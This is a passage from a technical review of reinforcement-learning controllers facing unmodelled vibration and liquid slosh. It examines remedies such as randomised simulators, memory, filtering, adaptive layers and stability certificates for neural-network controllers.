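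A natural next step would be to train a policy on the rigid craft and run it on the flexible one. The result would depend heavily on where the gyroscopes and the wheels that turn the craft are mounted. Many spacecraft carry both on the same rigid central body, so rotation is measured where torque is applied. On such a craft, a rigid-trained policy that behaves roughly like rate feedback would damp the flexible modes and may pass the test easily.

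Long lags could still undermine this arrangement, but the modes in Meijkamp's model are slow, with the fastest taking about 25 seconds per cycle. Rate feedback adds energy to a mode only when the lag exceeds a quarter of a cycle, which is about 6 seconds for the fastest mode, and the controller issued a new command every second. A successful run on this spacecraft would therefore be weak evidence about a rocket, whose engine and gyroscopes are not a matching pair.

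### A beam with modes left out

A vibrating beam is convenient for a direct test because an engineer can train a policy on the first mode and then add the others. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko–Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (Rodrigues, 2026) comes close to this by comparing learned controllers for a beam with one, two and three modes. Their advantage shrank as the number of modes grew, and with three modes the vibration energy under learned control was 1.5 per cent higher than with no control.

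Rodrigues trained a separate policy for each version of the beam, and each policy practised on all the modes it later faced, so the poor result is not an effect of modes missing from training. He attributes it to the difficulty of controlling several modes with one actuator, and to not increasing the network size or training time as the problem grew. He explicitly does not treat it as a clear instability.

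Running the one-mode policy on the three-mode beam would not answer the question either, because the simulator supplies the displacement and speed of each mode as separate numbers. A one-mode policy would receive only the first mode's values, however hard the other modes were vibrating. In Balas's terms, there would be control spillover but no observation spillover.

The energy equation shows what would happen. If q₁′, q₂′ and q₃′ are the speeds of the three modes and b₁, b₂ and b₃ say how strongly the command a drives each of them, the total energy E changes as

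E′ = a(b₁q₁′ + b₂q₂′ + b₃q₃′).

Suppose the one-mode policy acts as a damper, a = −k b₁q₁′. It steadily removes energy from the first mode, but while that mode lasts, the command also pushes the other two, sometimes adding energy and sometimes removing it. The command fades as the first mode dies away. The higher modes then keep vibrating, because this beam model has no friction, but they can't grow any further.

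A real sensor would measure the movement of a point on the beam, which mixes all three modes. The damper would then respond to c₁q₁′ + c₂q₂′ + c₃q₃′, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on where the sensor is. Gevarter's formula implies that a higher mode can then grow if its b and c have opposite signs while the first mode's b and c have the same sign. A useful test therefore has to give the policy readings from a realistic sensor, preferably at several positions. It should also run long enough to show slow growth. If a mode doubles every 30 seconds, it grows by only about 60 per cent in 20 seconds, the length of Rodrigues's simulations.

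### The step to real aircraft and spacecraft

All four studies used simulated plants. The spacecraft and rockets in the flight record had conventionally designed controllers, so their failures can't be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail. Neumark designed the Citation policy with flight tests in mind, but it had not flown when the thesis was published.

The policy was tested at only one speed, weight and altitude, without turbulence. Neumark recommends further tests close to a stall, where the aircraft's response is much less linear. The policy with memory needs more calculation at each step, and the aircraft's computer may not be able to run it 100 times a second. Aviation authorities would also want evidence that a neural network behaves predictably in unfamiliar conditions, which is hard to provide when training runs that differ only in their random starting values give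 such different results.

Loettgen and colleagues rule out training satellite controllers in orbit for now, because an untrained policy could endanger the spacecraft and the onboard computer is too weak. The policy therefore has to learn from a simulator on the ground, and it may not encounter motion missing from that simulator until after launch.

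## Can training make a learned controller cope with hidden dynamics?

A policy can learn to handle sloshing or bending if its simulator includes that motion. Preparing it for motion missing from the simulator is harder. Designers then depend on gentler commands or an extra control layer that makes corrections during operation, but both can make the unmodelled motion worse.

### Putting the missing motion into the simulator

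In the example of two masses on a spring, adding the spring to the simulator changes which policy earns the most reward. With the sensor on B, any policy of the form u = −k₁y − k₂y′ with k₂ above about 0.4 makes the spring's vibration grow, and the growing displacement reduces the reward. In the rigid simulator, k₂ = 2.83 had earned the most. A policy restricted to these two gains must become much slower, while a policy with memory could learn something like a notch filter. The trials must also be long enough for the growth to affect the reward. At k₂ = 0.5 the vibration doubles only every 28 seconds, so it would hardly change the reward in a ten-second trial.

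The motion added to represent slosh can be as simple as a pendulum's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Super Twisting Controller for Liquid Slosh Control Problem*, Shakya, Bithel and colleagues simulated liquid as a pendulum in a container that moves 175 mm along a straight line. They used reinforcement learning to choose three gains of a conventional controller. All three gains were lower than in an earlier design, and the largest slosh angle and the largest force both fell by more than half. The earlier gains were easy to improve on because their designers had chosen them only to guarantee stability.

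In near-weightlessness, liquid can break up into separate blobs, so a pendulum is a poor substitute for it. In *MPC-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Space Robotic Control*, Ramezani, Alandihallaj and colleagues (2025) therefore used *computational fluid dynamics* to train policies that dock a tanker satellite. This method divides the tank into small cells, here 500,000, and calculates the flow through each. A *predictive controller*, which uses a model to plan the best commands over a coming period, supplied a reference path but did not account for slosh. The reward penalised departures from this path, thruster use, and the liquid's force and torque on the satellite.

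They ran more than 1,000 simulated dockings for each method. Policies trained without the reference path succeeded in 78 or 81 per cent of them, depending on the algorithm, and policies trained with it succeeded in 92 or 96 per cent. All four policies were trained with the liquid present, so these figures show the benefit of the reference path, not of simulating slosh. In a separate comparison, the predictive controller alone left the fuel moving, while the best policy brought it almost to rest.

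Ramezani and colleagues also tested policies on a physical platform that floats on air bearings in the University of Luxembourg's Zero-G Lab. They pushed it by hand four times, and the policy trained with a reference path quickly brought it back each time. But the platform carried no liquid, so the slosh results come only from simulation, and some of the simulation's published numbers conflict. A sphere of 1 m radius filled to 10 per cent with the stated liquid would hold about 380 kg, more than the stated maximum of 300 kg.

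In *Intelligent control of fluid transport on mobile rovers to minimize spillage*, Zhussupova, Abdikalikova and Nurtas simulated a Mars rover with a robotic arm that tilts and shifts a container to calm the liquid inside. Over 28 drives, their policy reduced peak wave height by 62 per cent and spillage from 0.45 to 0.10 litres compared with a tuned conventional controller. The policy received the position of the liquid's centre of mass directly from the simulator. A real rover would have to estimate or measure that position.

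The rover policy also trained with one container, one fill level and Martian gravity. Under Earth's stronger gravity, the same container would slosh about 1.6 times as fast. Zhussupova and colleagues suggest adapting the method to Earth by changing the gravity in the simulator, but the policy would probably need retraining.

The computation that simulation requires also limits training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch My Beer*, consider fluid simulation too computationally demanding to run while a policy learns by trial and error. They used it beforehand to check example movements for a robot that carries open containers, then trained the robot's controller on those examples. They report smoother transport than with other learned controllers.

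A faster slosh model, fitted to fluid simulations, can replace them. In *Knowing What You Carry*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a pickup truck carrying a water tank, whose controller must select manoeuvres that won't roll the truck over. Simulating 16 five-second manoeuvres with the full liquid model took 18 seconds on one graphics processor. A simple slosh model with a learned correction evaluated 4,096 manoeuvres in less than 0.05 seconds.

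The added model must reproduce the timing correctly. If the simulator contains the spring but places the sensor on A, the policy with k₂ = 2.83 damps the vibration and earns a good reward, but it fails as before on a real machine with the sensor on B.

### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy on many versions of the plant. At the start of each trial, the simulator draws parameters such as mass or friction at random. Training maximises the average reward over the draws, so the policy can't rely on any one set of values.

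Randomising a rigid model still produces only rigid plants. Let the mass M of the rigid model vary from 1 to 3, where the designer had assumed 2. With the original policy, the loop obeys

My″ + 2.83y′ + 2y = 0,

which is stable for every positive M. Its damping ratio varies only from 1.0 to 0.58, so no trial reveals a fault. The best rate gain for each mass is 2√M, which runs from 2 to 3.5, still far above the 0.4 that the spring allows with the sensor on B. Adding a random stiffness κ changes the last term to (2 + κ)y, which is again harmless for any positive κ. Random masses and stiffnesses move the existing mode but never create a second one.

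Thorat, Singh and Nayek (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, show that a controller can tolerate wrong parameters when its model has the right structure. They designed a controller for one mass on a spring using arbitrary values, including a negative damping coefficient, and it still reduced the vibration of a different simulated mass and spring. The assumed model had a single mode, like the simulated system, and its frequency was only about 6 per cent too high, although they describe the model as entirely incorrect.

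Randomisation helps against a hidden mode once the simulator contains that mode. In the two-mass example with the sensor on B, the largest safe rate gain is about 4c, where c is the strength of the damper, and it hardly depends on the spring's stiffness. So randomising the stiffness alone would not lower the gain of a policy without memory. If c varies from 0.05 to 0.2, the limit varies from 0.2 to 0.8, and such a policy must keep its rate gain k₂ below 0.2 to be safe in every trial. With the original damping ratio of 0.71, its rigid response would have a natural frequency of about 0.07 radians per second, compared with 1 in the original design.

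Maximising the average reward doesn't guarantee even this much caution. If only a few draws are unstable and the vibration grows slowly, a policy that fails on those draws but responds faster on the others may have a higher average reward.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2025), in *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression*, applied randomisation to a simulated car powertrain. Its parts vibrate against springs, and a gap between them, called *backlash*, briefly disconnects the motor from the car body whenever the force reverses. The researchers varied the masses of the motor side and the car body by up to 50 per cent in either direction. When the parts are in contact, the slowest vibration mode is at about 22 radians per second with the model's original values, and between about 18 and 31 with the random masses.

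They compared a conventional linear controller, a policy trained with randomisation, and a combination that adds the policy's command to the linear controller's. The table gives the total tracking error over four seconds, where lower is better.

| Simulated powertrain | No control | Linear controller | Randomised policy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected masses, no backlash | 2.69 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
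| Both masses 50% lighter | 4.00 | 3.33 | 1.74 | 0.79 |
| Both masses 50% heavier | 5.86 | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.55 |
| Heavy body, light motor side | 4.59 | 1.35 | 1.99 | 0.95 |

The linear controller was best when its model was exact but came close to instability with light masses. The randomised policy never became unstable, but it left more vibration than the combination in every case. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute this to both an overly conservative policy and unfinished training, since the policy had only 300 trials. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

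The powertrain model always included the vibration, and the tests stayed within the training range. The results are good evidence that randomisation helps when a mode is known but its frequency is uncertain. They do not show whether it helps with a mode missing from the model.

Training over a wider range of dynamics can produce a worse policy. In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained policies to balance a two-link pendulum while its masses and motor strength varied. They found a good policy with masses up to four times the expected values and motor strength down to half. When they widened the ranges to allow masses up to six times the expected values and motor strength down to 30 per cent, the policies got worse, even with a higher torque limit.

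### Giving the policy a memory

A single position reading does not reveal whether a vibration is present, but a sequence of readings can. If y is a pure, undamped oscillation at frequency ω, readings taken T seconds apart satisfy

y(t + T) + y(t − T) = 2 cos(ωT) y(t).

Three exact readings are normally enough to find the frequency, as long as T is less than half a cycle. Real readings are noisy and mix the vibration with the rest of the motion, so the policy needs a longer record, which may be several seconds for slow slosh.

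A policy with memory can therefore work out which of the randomised plants it is controlling and adjust its commands. Yonezawa and colleagues gave their powertrain policy a long short-term memory layer, like the one in Neumark's aircraft policy. When they replaced it with an ordinary network, the combined controller left noticeable vibration when the masses were light. They published this comparison for only one powertrain, so it is a limited test of whether memory helps.

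A controller can also use memory to estimate the current state of a motion whose properties are already known. Without a sensor in the truck's tank, Zhu and colleagues estimate how the liquid is moving by feeding the truck's recorded motion into a slosh model. They measure load shift on a scale from 0, where the left and right wheels carry equal load, to 1, where one side carries all of it. With a wide tank, removing the slosh estimate raised the error in the predicted load shift near the rollover limit from 0.036 to 0.079.

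The estimate also affected the choice of manoeuvre. In each of 48 pairs of tests, the truck started in the same state, once with the liquid settled and once with it still moving. The planner chose different manoeuvres for the two tests in 28 pairs when it had the estimate, but in only 6 when it didn't. A planner with the full simulation's answers would have done so in 34. Evidence for a safety benefit is weaker, since avoidable unsafe choices fell only from 15 to 11 in 60 decisions, which could be chance.

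The slosh model's estimate was useful because the wide tank's slosh frequency, 0.60 hertz, was within the range that ordinary manoeuvres excite. In a narrower tank at 0.81 hertz, Zhu and colleagues found no case in which the liquid's earlier motion changed the best decision. They also gave the system a small network with memory that read the same history, but the network added little to the slosh model's estimate. Their system plans manoeuvres rather than acting as a policy, and they tested it only in simulation, with noise-free signals.

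A policy with memory can respond wrongly to an unfamiliar mode. With the sensor on B, such a policy could learn to damp the spring's vibration by responding to readings from half a cycle (0.31 seconds) earlier.

If the real spring is four times as stiff, the mode's frequency rises to 20 radians per second. The same delay is a full cycle at this frequency, so the response has the wrong sign again. The vibration doubles about every 1.4 seconds, not much slower than the 1.1 seconds under the original policy without memory. Training over a range of stiffnesses could teach the policy to measure the frequency and choose a suitable delay, but it might still fail at frequencies outside those it was trained on.

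A different sign at the sensor would be worse, because the policy cannot infer it from the frequency alone. It would have to infer the sign from how the vibration responds to its commands, and training does not reward this if the sign is the same in every trial.

### Making the commands smoother

A designer can add a penalty to the reward for sudden changes in command, or place a filter between the policy and the actuator. Unlike a filter, a penalty affects only behaviour that occurs in the simulator. The policy that fails with the sensor on B already gives smooth commands in the rigid simulator, because nothing there vibrates at 10 radians per second. On the real plant, its gains determine how strongly it responds to the vibration.

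A low-pass filter weakens fast commands whatever their cause. Two identical 3/(s + 3) stages in series reduce the gain at 10 radians per second by a factor of 12. This lowers the loop gain at the spring's mode from about 7 to about 0.6, which is low enough to gain-stabilise the mode.

The filter also delays slower commands, and this can destabilise slosh. In a simple example, a small mass of 0.1 is attached by a spring to a rigid body of mass 2 and swings at 3 radians per second, like liquid in a tank. The motor pushes the body, and the sensor measures the body's position. Without the filter, the policy u = −2y − 2.83y′ gives the swing a damping ratio of 1.1 per cent, even if the swing itself has no friction. The filter adds 90° of lag at 3 radians per second, which changes the damping ratio to −0.2 per cent. The swing then doubles in size in just under two minutes, and the slight friction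 of a smooth tank would not stop the growth.

The filter also reduces the damping ratio of the body's own motion from 0.71 to about 0.16, a drop that a designer would notice in the rigid simulator. Training with the filter lets the policy compensate for some of the lag. But the policy may do so by issuing stronger high-frequency commands, which partly cancels the filter's effect.

Experiments with real liquid suggest that good timing can be better than smoothness alone. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) describes a robot arm that stops quickly without spilling the liquid it carries. Its predictive controller brakes hard when its slosh model predicts that this is safe. The real liquid usually stayed within about 1° of the chosen slosh limit, although the model may underestimate slosh in shallow containers. The controller is not learned and,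 unlike a simple filter, requires a model of how the liquid moves.

### Adding an adaptive layer

An adaptive layer works alongside a policy whose own parameters stay fixed. Cheng and colleagues used *L1 adaptive control*, the method that Snyder and colleagues flew on a small aircraft. The layer has three parts:

1. A predictor uses the training model to calculate how the plant should move in response to its commands.
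2. An estimator compares the prediction with the measured motion and treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance.
3. The layer subtracts the part of that disturbance that the motor can cancel, after a filter has removed its fastest changes.

If this works, the real plant behaves much like the one in training, and the policy needs no retraining.

They tested the layer on a *Pendubot*, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the first joint. Two policies, one trained on a fixed simulator and the other on a randomised one, had to swing both links up and balance them. The table shows whether each succeeded on the real machine.

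| Change to the machine | Fixed simulator | Fixed, with layer | Randomised simulator | Randomised, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motor command halved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 270 g added to the second link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motor command cut to 60%, 90 g added | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motor command halved, 450 g added | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rubber band attached | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

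Of these four combinations, only the randomised policy with the layer passed every test. A third policy, trained by a different method, passed two of the six tests without the layer and all six with it.

None of these changes added a mode to the Pendubot, which had the same four state variables in every test as in the simulator. The weaker motor and heavier links changed the values of parameters, and the rubber band added a force that depends on the link angles, which the controller already measures.

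The theory behind the layer has the same limit. It describes the altered machine as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)Λu + d(t, x),

where x is the known state, f and g come from the training model, Λ is the unknown strength of the actuators and d is everything else. Cheng and colleagues include unmodelled dynamics in d, but they assume limits on its size and on how fast it changes. With a hidden pendulum, this brings back the circularity that troubled earlier adaptive controllers, because the limits hold only if the swing stays bounded.

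The two-mass example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the layer's estimates are immediate and exact, and its filter is K/(s + K), where K is the filter's bandwidth. For the rigid model 2y″ = u, the layer takes 2y″ − u to be a disturbance. If u_p is the policy's own command, the total command works out as

u = (1 + K/s)u_p − 2Ky′.

The layer therefore adds 2K to the rate gain. When the sensor is on B, a slow policy with a rate gain of 0.2 is stable by itself but becomes unstable once K exceeds about 0.1 radians per second. The Pendubot's filters had bandwidths of 100 to 150.

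With the sensor on A, the loop stays stable, but a strong layer can reduce the damping. The original policy gives the flexible mode a damping ratio of 8 per cent. Adding a layer with K = 150 reduces it to about 2 per cent, because the layer holds A so firmly to its expected path that B swings on the spring almost by itself.

The hardware tests hinted at this conflict. The randomised policy already had high gains, and Cheng and colleagues had to lower K from 150 to 100 on the unmodified machine to avoid large vibrations near the upright position. This shows that the layer and the policy can't be tuned separately, but it doesn't prove there was a hidden mode, because they do not identify what was vibrating.

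### What the designer has to know

The remedies differ mainly in how much they require the designer to know about the missing motion.

| Remedy | What the designer must know | Risk if a mode was not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Add the motion to the simulator | That it exists, and its frequency, damping and sign at the sensor | Training does not penalise a policy that excites it |
| Domain randomisation | That it exists, and a range for each of those properties | The same, however widely the other parameters vary |
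| Memory | The same ranges, and how long a record the policy needs | The policy may time its response for the wrong mode |
| Filtered commands | The lowest frequency and highest peak of the fast modes, and whether any slow mode lies near the bandwidth | Added lag may feed energy to a slow mode |
| Adaptive layer | A good model of the main motion, and the frequency up to which it is reliable | The layer may amplify the mode while trying to cancel it |

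Filtering requires the least knowledge of the hidden dynamics, because a designer can often put a lower limit on the bending frequencies without knowing each mode. It suits structures whose bending is much faster than the motion under control. Slosh is usually too slow to filter out this way, so a better starting point is to model it in the simulator and randomly vary the fill level, damping and tank position. Giving the policy memory is most useful when combined with this variation, because the policy can then identify the conditions it is operating in.

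None of these experiments left a mode out of training, applied a remedy and then tested the policy on a plant with that mode. The Pendubot would suit this test, since Pei and Rothhaar showed with their rig that a small free pendulum is enough to add a mode. An engineer could hang the pendulum from the second link and run the same policies with and without the layer.

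## Can stability be proved for dynamics that were left out of the model?

A designer can prove that a loop is stable without knowing exactly what the model leaves out. Such a proof, called a *stability certificate*, needs only a limit on how strongly the missing dynamics can respond, and it holds for every plant within that limit. The simplest kind applies to linear loops, and researchers have recently extended it to neural networks.

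### The small-gain test

Let L be the loop response calculated from the model, and let the real loop response be L(1 + Δ), where Δ is the model's relative error. At the edge of instability the real loop response equals −1 at some frequency. Now

1 + L(1 + Δ) = (1 + L)(1 + TΔ), with T = L/(1 + L).

The factor 1 + L is never zero if the design is stable on the model, so the real loop can reach the edge only if TΔ = −1. Suppose instead that

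|T(iω)Δ(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

The loop then stays stable as the error grows from zero to its full size, because it never reaches the edge of instability. This is the *small-gain test*. It requires the error Δ to be stable itself, which rules out omitted motion that grows without any control. T is close to 1 at frequencies well below the bandwidth and small above it, so the test allows large errors only above the bandwidth, where the controller does little.

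In the example of two masses on a spring, with the sensor on B, dividing the real response by the rigid model's gives

Δ = −s²/(s² + 2cs + 2k).

At 1 radian per second the error is about 1 per cent. At 10 radians per second it peaks at 50 (5,000 per cent), while the rigid loop's response T is about 0.14. Their product is about 7, so the test gives no guarantee. The loop passes if the structure has about 7 per cent damping, or if the designer makes the loop about seven times slower. These limits match the earlier exact calculation for this plant.

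With the sensor on A, the error has the same size but the opposite sign, so the product is again 7 and the test fails, even though that loop is stable. The test doesn't account for phase. At the mode's frequency, TΔ is about −7 with the sensor on B and +7 with the sensor on A, and only the negative value is dangerous. A failed small-gain test therefore doesn't show that a loop is unstable.

A passed test is just as easy to misread. On the rigid model, T never exceeds 1.27, so the original policy passes for any relative error up to 79 per cent at all frequencies. That certificate is correct, but the policy would still destabilise the real masses, because the spring's error is more than sixty times the certified limit in a narrow band around 10 radians per second.

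Slosh is harder to certify this way because its frequency lies near the bandwidth. The small mass used earlier to imitate liquid is a twentieth of the body's mass and swings at 3 radians per second, where T is about 0.48. With the 0.03 per cent damping of a smooth tank, the relative error peaks at roughly 80, so its product with T is about 40 and the test fails. With the 3.7 per cent damping that Orr gives for a ring baffle, the product is about 0.3 and the test passes. Without baffles, the designer has to include the slosh in the model.

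### From linear loops to neural networks

The test above assumes that the controller is linear. A neural network is nonlinear, but only because of its activation functions, which are simple enough to bound. For example, tanh always lies between zero and a straight line of slope 1. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) replace each activation function with bounds of this kind and prove stability for every function that satisfies them.

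A network with a single unit is enough to show the method. Let the plant be x′ = x + u, which runs away without control, and let the policy be u = −2 tanh x. Define V = x². If V always falls, the plant returns to rest. Writing w for tanh x,

V′ = 2x² − 4xw.

The limits 0 and 1 on w/x are too loose to prove stability, because V grows when w/x is near 0. But for |x| up to some b, w/x is at least tanh(b)/b. If b is below 1.915, this lower limit is above 0.5, and V′ is negative for every such x except 0. The plant therefore returns to rest from any starting point less than 1.915 away.

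A loop's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which it returns to rest. In this example the proof covers the whole region, because at x = 1.915 the policy's push toward rest exactly balances the plant's drift away from it. With more states and more units, the certified region is usually smaller than the true one.

Now add unmodelled dynamics. Let the real plant be x′ = x + u + q, where q is the response of something unknown that the commands excite. Suppose that over any period from the start, the energy of q (its square, summed over time) is at most 1 per cent of the energy of u. In symbols,

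∫ (0.01u² − q²) dt ≥ 0, from the start to any later time.

This is an *integral quadratic constraint*. It limits q without specifying its equations or its number of states. Whenever w/x is above 0.556, a little algebra gives

V′ + 9(0.01u² − q²) ≤ 0.

Summing over time removes the unknown term, because its total can't be negative, and shows that V never exceeds its starting value. The certified region shrinks from 1.915 to about 1.68, and within it the loop is stable for every q that satisfies the constraint.

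For a real network, a computer has to find a function like V and suitable multipliers like the 9, using *semidefinite programming*, a standard type of optimisation over matrices. Yin and colleagues used this method on a simulated car that steers to keep its lane at 28 metres per second. Its policy was a network with two layers of 32 tanh units, trained by reinforcement learning. To represent an imperfect steering actuator, they added unknown linear dynamics whose response was at most 10 per cent of the command at any frequency.

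The program certified a region of attraction for all such actuators. A second type of constraint, which uses the limited slope of tanh from one time step to the next, enlarged that region to about 1.9 times its original volume, judging from the determinants in the paper. The size of the allowed error was 0.1 in both cases, whereas the missing spring has a relative error of 50.

The certificate also assumes that any internal state of the unknown dynamics starts at zero, as Yin and colleagues note. For slosh, this means the liquid would have to be still when the certificate begins to apply, because a wave already in the tank could push the plant out of its certified region. The second stage of Falcon 1 may not have met this condition, since it began its burn with a knock and a hard turn.

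### Training a network that keeps its certificate

A check on a finished network can fail without showing how to repair the network. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, instead enforce the guarantee during training. After each reinforcement-learning step, their algorithm searches for a certificate of closed-loop dissipativity. If it finds none, it moves the network's parameters to nearby values that have one, and training continues.

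The guarantee is *dissipativity*. To prove it, one chooses a stored quantity S, similar to energy, and a supply rate s, and shows that S never rises by more than the total supplied. With s = 0, the guarantee amounts to stability. With s = γ²d² − e², it limits how much a disturbance d can affect an output e.

The first experiment used an inverted pendulum and a reward that only penalised effort. Ordinary networks quickly learned to do nothing and let the pendulum fall. The constrained network had to keep it upright, and learned to do so with about a tenth of the effort penalty of a linear controller under the same constraint, though the pendulum took longer to settle.

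The amount of computation limits the size of the network. If the plant has n states and the network has N activation functions, the work needed to move the parameters grows as (n + N)⁶. With a two-state plant, going from 16 units to 256 would multiply that work by almost nine million, and the work of the check alone by about 35,000. Larger networks also trained less reliably. On the pendulum, the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 with 8 units, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32.

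### The flexible rod on a cart

The dissipativity study just described and *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, both from 2024, come closest to testing a certificate against a missing mode. In the second, Junnarkar and colleagues enforce a disk margin instead. Both studies simulate a 1 kg cart carrying an upright 1-metre metal rod with a 0.1 kg mass at the tip. The rod is fixed to the cart, so it can bend but not topple. The controller pushes the cart and measures the position of the tip, which resembles pushing A while measuring B.

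Training used the full model with the flexible rod. The guarantees, however, were for a rigid model with two states. The dissipativity study allowed for an error in that model of the form

(1/s)Δ(s), with |Δ| ≤ 0.1 at every frequency,

and required that a disturbance in the motor force have a limited effect on the cart's position and speed. The margin study required stability for every combined change of gain and phase in a disk that ensures at least 3 dB and 20°. These are the customary launch-vehicle margins for rigid motion with varied parameters. (On the scale where 1 means no tolerance, the disk margin is 1.43.)

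Both constrained networks had two memory states and 16 tanh units. Each type of controller was trained three times. Trials lasted 2 seconds, or 2,000 time steps. The reward at each step was exp(−|x|²) + exp(−u²), where x is the state of the cart and rod, so the maximum total per trial was 4,000.

| Controller | Guarantee | Reward in the dissipativity study | Reward in the margin study |
|---|---|---|---|
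| Unconstrained networks | None | Highest | About 3,000 |
| Constrained network | Yes | Close to the same network without the constraint | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller | Same as the constrained network | Much lower | About 1,500 |
| Network with a penalty for violating the condition | Not ensured by training | About a quarter of the constrained network's | Not included |

In the margin study, the network earned about 50% more reward than the linear controller under the same guarantee. This is good evidence that a guarantee doesn't have to remove the benefit of using a network. The penalty method did badly because a penalty weight large enough to satisfy the condition also kept the network near its starting point.

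The rewards are a poor measure of control, though. A controller that does nothing receives 1 per step from the effort term, or 2,000 over a trial, which is more than the certified linear controller's total. In the dissipativity study, the unconstrained networks scored highest but did not stabilise the system. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute this to the reward's weight on small effort. A 2-second trial also gives a drifting cart little time to lose reward.

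### Does the rod lie inside the bound?

The guarantee covers the real rod only if the rod's difference from the rigid model fits inside the assumed error. Junnarkar and colleagues chose the value 0.1 for this purpose, and their plot shows the flexible model within the limits.

The masses and damping printed in the paper give a slightly different answer. Working out the difference between the two models gives

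Δ(s) = −0.94s/(s² + 8.6s + ω_f²),

where ω_f is the frequency of the bending mode. This peaks at 0.94/8.6, or about 0.11, whatever the rod's stiffness. (The calculation assumes that a mass the paper writes as m_r, without defining it, is the 0.1 kg at the tip.) If so, the rod is just outside the set that the certificate covers.

A difference of a tenth can decide whether the loop is stable. For example, a linear controller might push the cart with 9.5 newtons for each metre per second at the tip, plus a weak term for position. For an error of 0.1, the small-gain product is 0.95, which is below 1, so the loop passes the test. But on the flexible rod as printed, the largest safe rate gain is about 9.1, so this controller makes the vibration grow. The vibration doubles only about every four seconds, so a two-second trial would hardly show the growth. The trained network may still be stable,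 and it brought the rod to rest in the published simulation, but the certificate, taken strictly, doesn't prove that it always will.

In the margin study, the gap is much wider. If the rod has the stiffness of steel, its bending mode is at about 244 radians per second. The certified disk allows the plant to respond at most 1.43 times as strongly as the rigid model. The flexible rod exceeds that limit at about 128 radians per second, and at the bending frequency it responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid model. The network may well control the rod, since it trained on the flexible model, but the margin on the rigid model does not prove that it does.

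The two bounds differ in shape. A disk margin allows the same relative error at every frequency, while the bound in the dissipativity study, written as a relative error, is 0.12ω, which is 12 per cent at 1 radian per second and about 2,900 per cent at 244. Leaving flexibility out of the model produces an error of roughly this second shape, small at low frequencies and very large near the mode, so a useful bound has to grow with frequency too.

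Both proofs also treat time as continuous, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. Junnarkar and colleagues note that their guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to their own simulation.

### Networks that are stable by design

Another approach builds the stability guarantee into the structure of the policy, so that training cannot break it. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary controller that already stabilises the plant and a model that predicts each measurement. The network receives only the difference between the predicted and actual measurements, called the surprise, and adds a correction to the ordinary controller's command.

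If the model is exact, its predictions already account for the network's commands, so these commands cause no prediction errors. No feedback path then runs through the network, so any network that is stable by itself leaves the loop stable. Barbara and colleagues use a type of network that is stable for every value of its parameters. Training can therefore use trials of any length and any reward, even one that ignores stability.

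For nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements and outside disturbances, the proven result is weaker than for simpler cases. Two copies of the loop that start in different states may not converge when unknown disturbances act on them, but their responses stay bounded.

With a hidden mode, the stability guarantee again requires a bound on the network's gain. If the prediction comes from the rigid two-mass model and the sensor is on B, the spring's vibration appears as a surprise, which is Balas's observation spillover. This creates a feedback path through the network. With a gentle ordinary controller, a force of 1 at 10 radians per second produces a surprise of about 0.25. By the small-gain test, the network is safe at that frequency if its gain from surprise to force is below about 4. Barbara and colleagues can limit a network's gain in this way, but someone has to supply the limit.

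### Tighter proofs

Activation functions are known exactly, so treating each one as any function between two lines discards information. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) keep quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the plant. For the rest they use α,β-CROWN, a program that divides the set of possible states into small boxes and calculates a guaranteed lower bound for the stability condition in each. The training process searches for states that violate the condition and uses them to improve the network.

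In two simulated examples, the regions certified in this way were up to 78 times as large as those from a method based on matrix inequalities. They were larger partly because a neural network can represent shapes of V that a quadratic formula can't. The neural-network method leaves out a tiny neighbourhood of the resting point, where the program can't confirm a strict inequality.

The 2026 method enlarges the region of attraction, so the plant can start further from rest, but this is different from allowing a larger model error. The method still assumes a constraint on the unknown part, and this kind of assumption is stricter because it must hold at each time step separately. A constraint that limits the unknown part's gain then forces its output to be zero whenever its input is zero. A spring or a tank of liquid keeps moving after the push has ended, so it violates the constraint however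 high the gain limit is. The limit on model error in Li's theorem for adaptive controllers has a similar weakness.

A certificate can also concern the path to the target as well as the final result. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare the uncertain plant under a neural controller with a trusted loop that starts from the same state. With y and ŷ as the two outputs, they calculate an upper limit γ for

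‖y − ŷ‖ / √(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the energy of y. If γ is below 1 and the trusted output has finite energy, the neural loop's output can't diverge. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the European Space Agency, and one of its two test problems is the guidance of an Apollo lander. The calculation again requires a constraint on the unmodelled part.

### Where the bound comes from

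All these methods take a bound on the model error as an input. The steering error of 0.1 was an assumption for a simulated car. For the rod, the researchers chose 0.1 by comparing the rigid model with the flexible one, so they already had a model of the motion that the rigid model left out. A designer who has such a model can usually design the controller for that motion directly, but otherwise has to get the bound from the machine.

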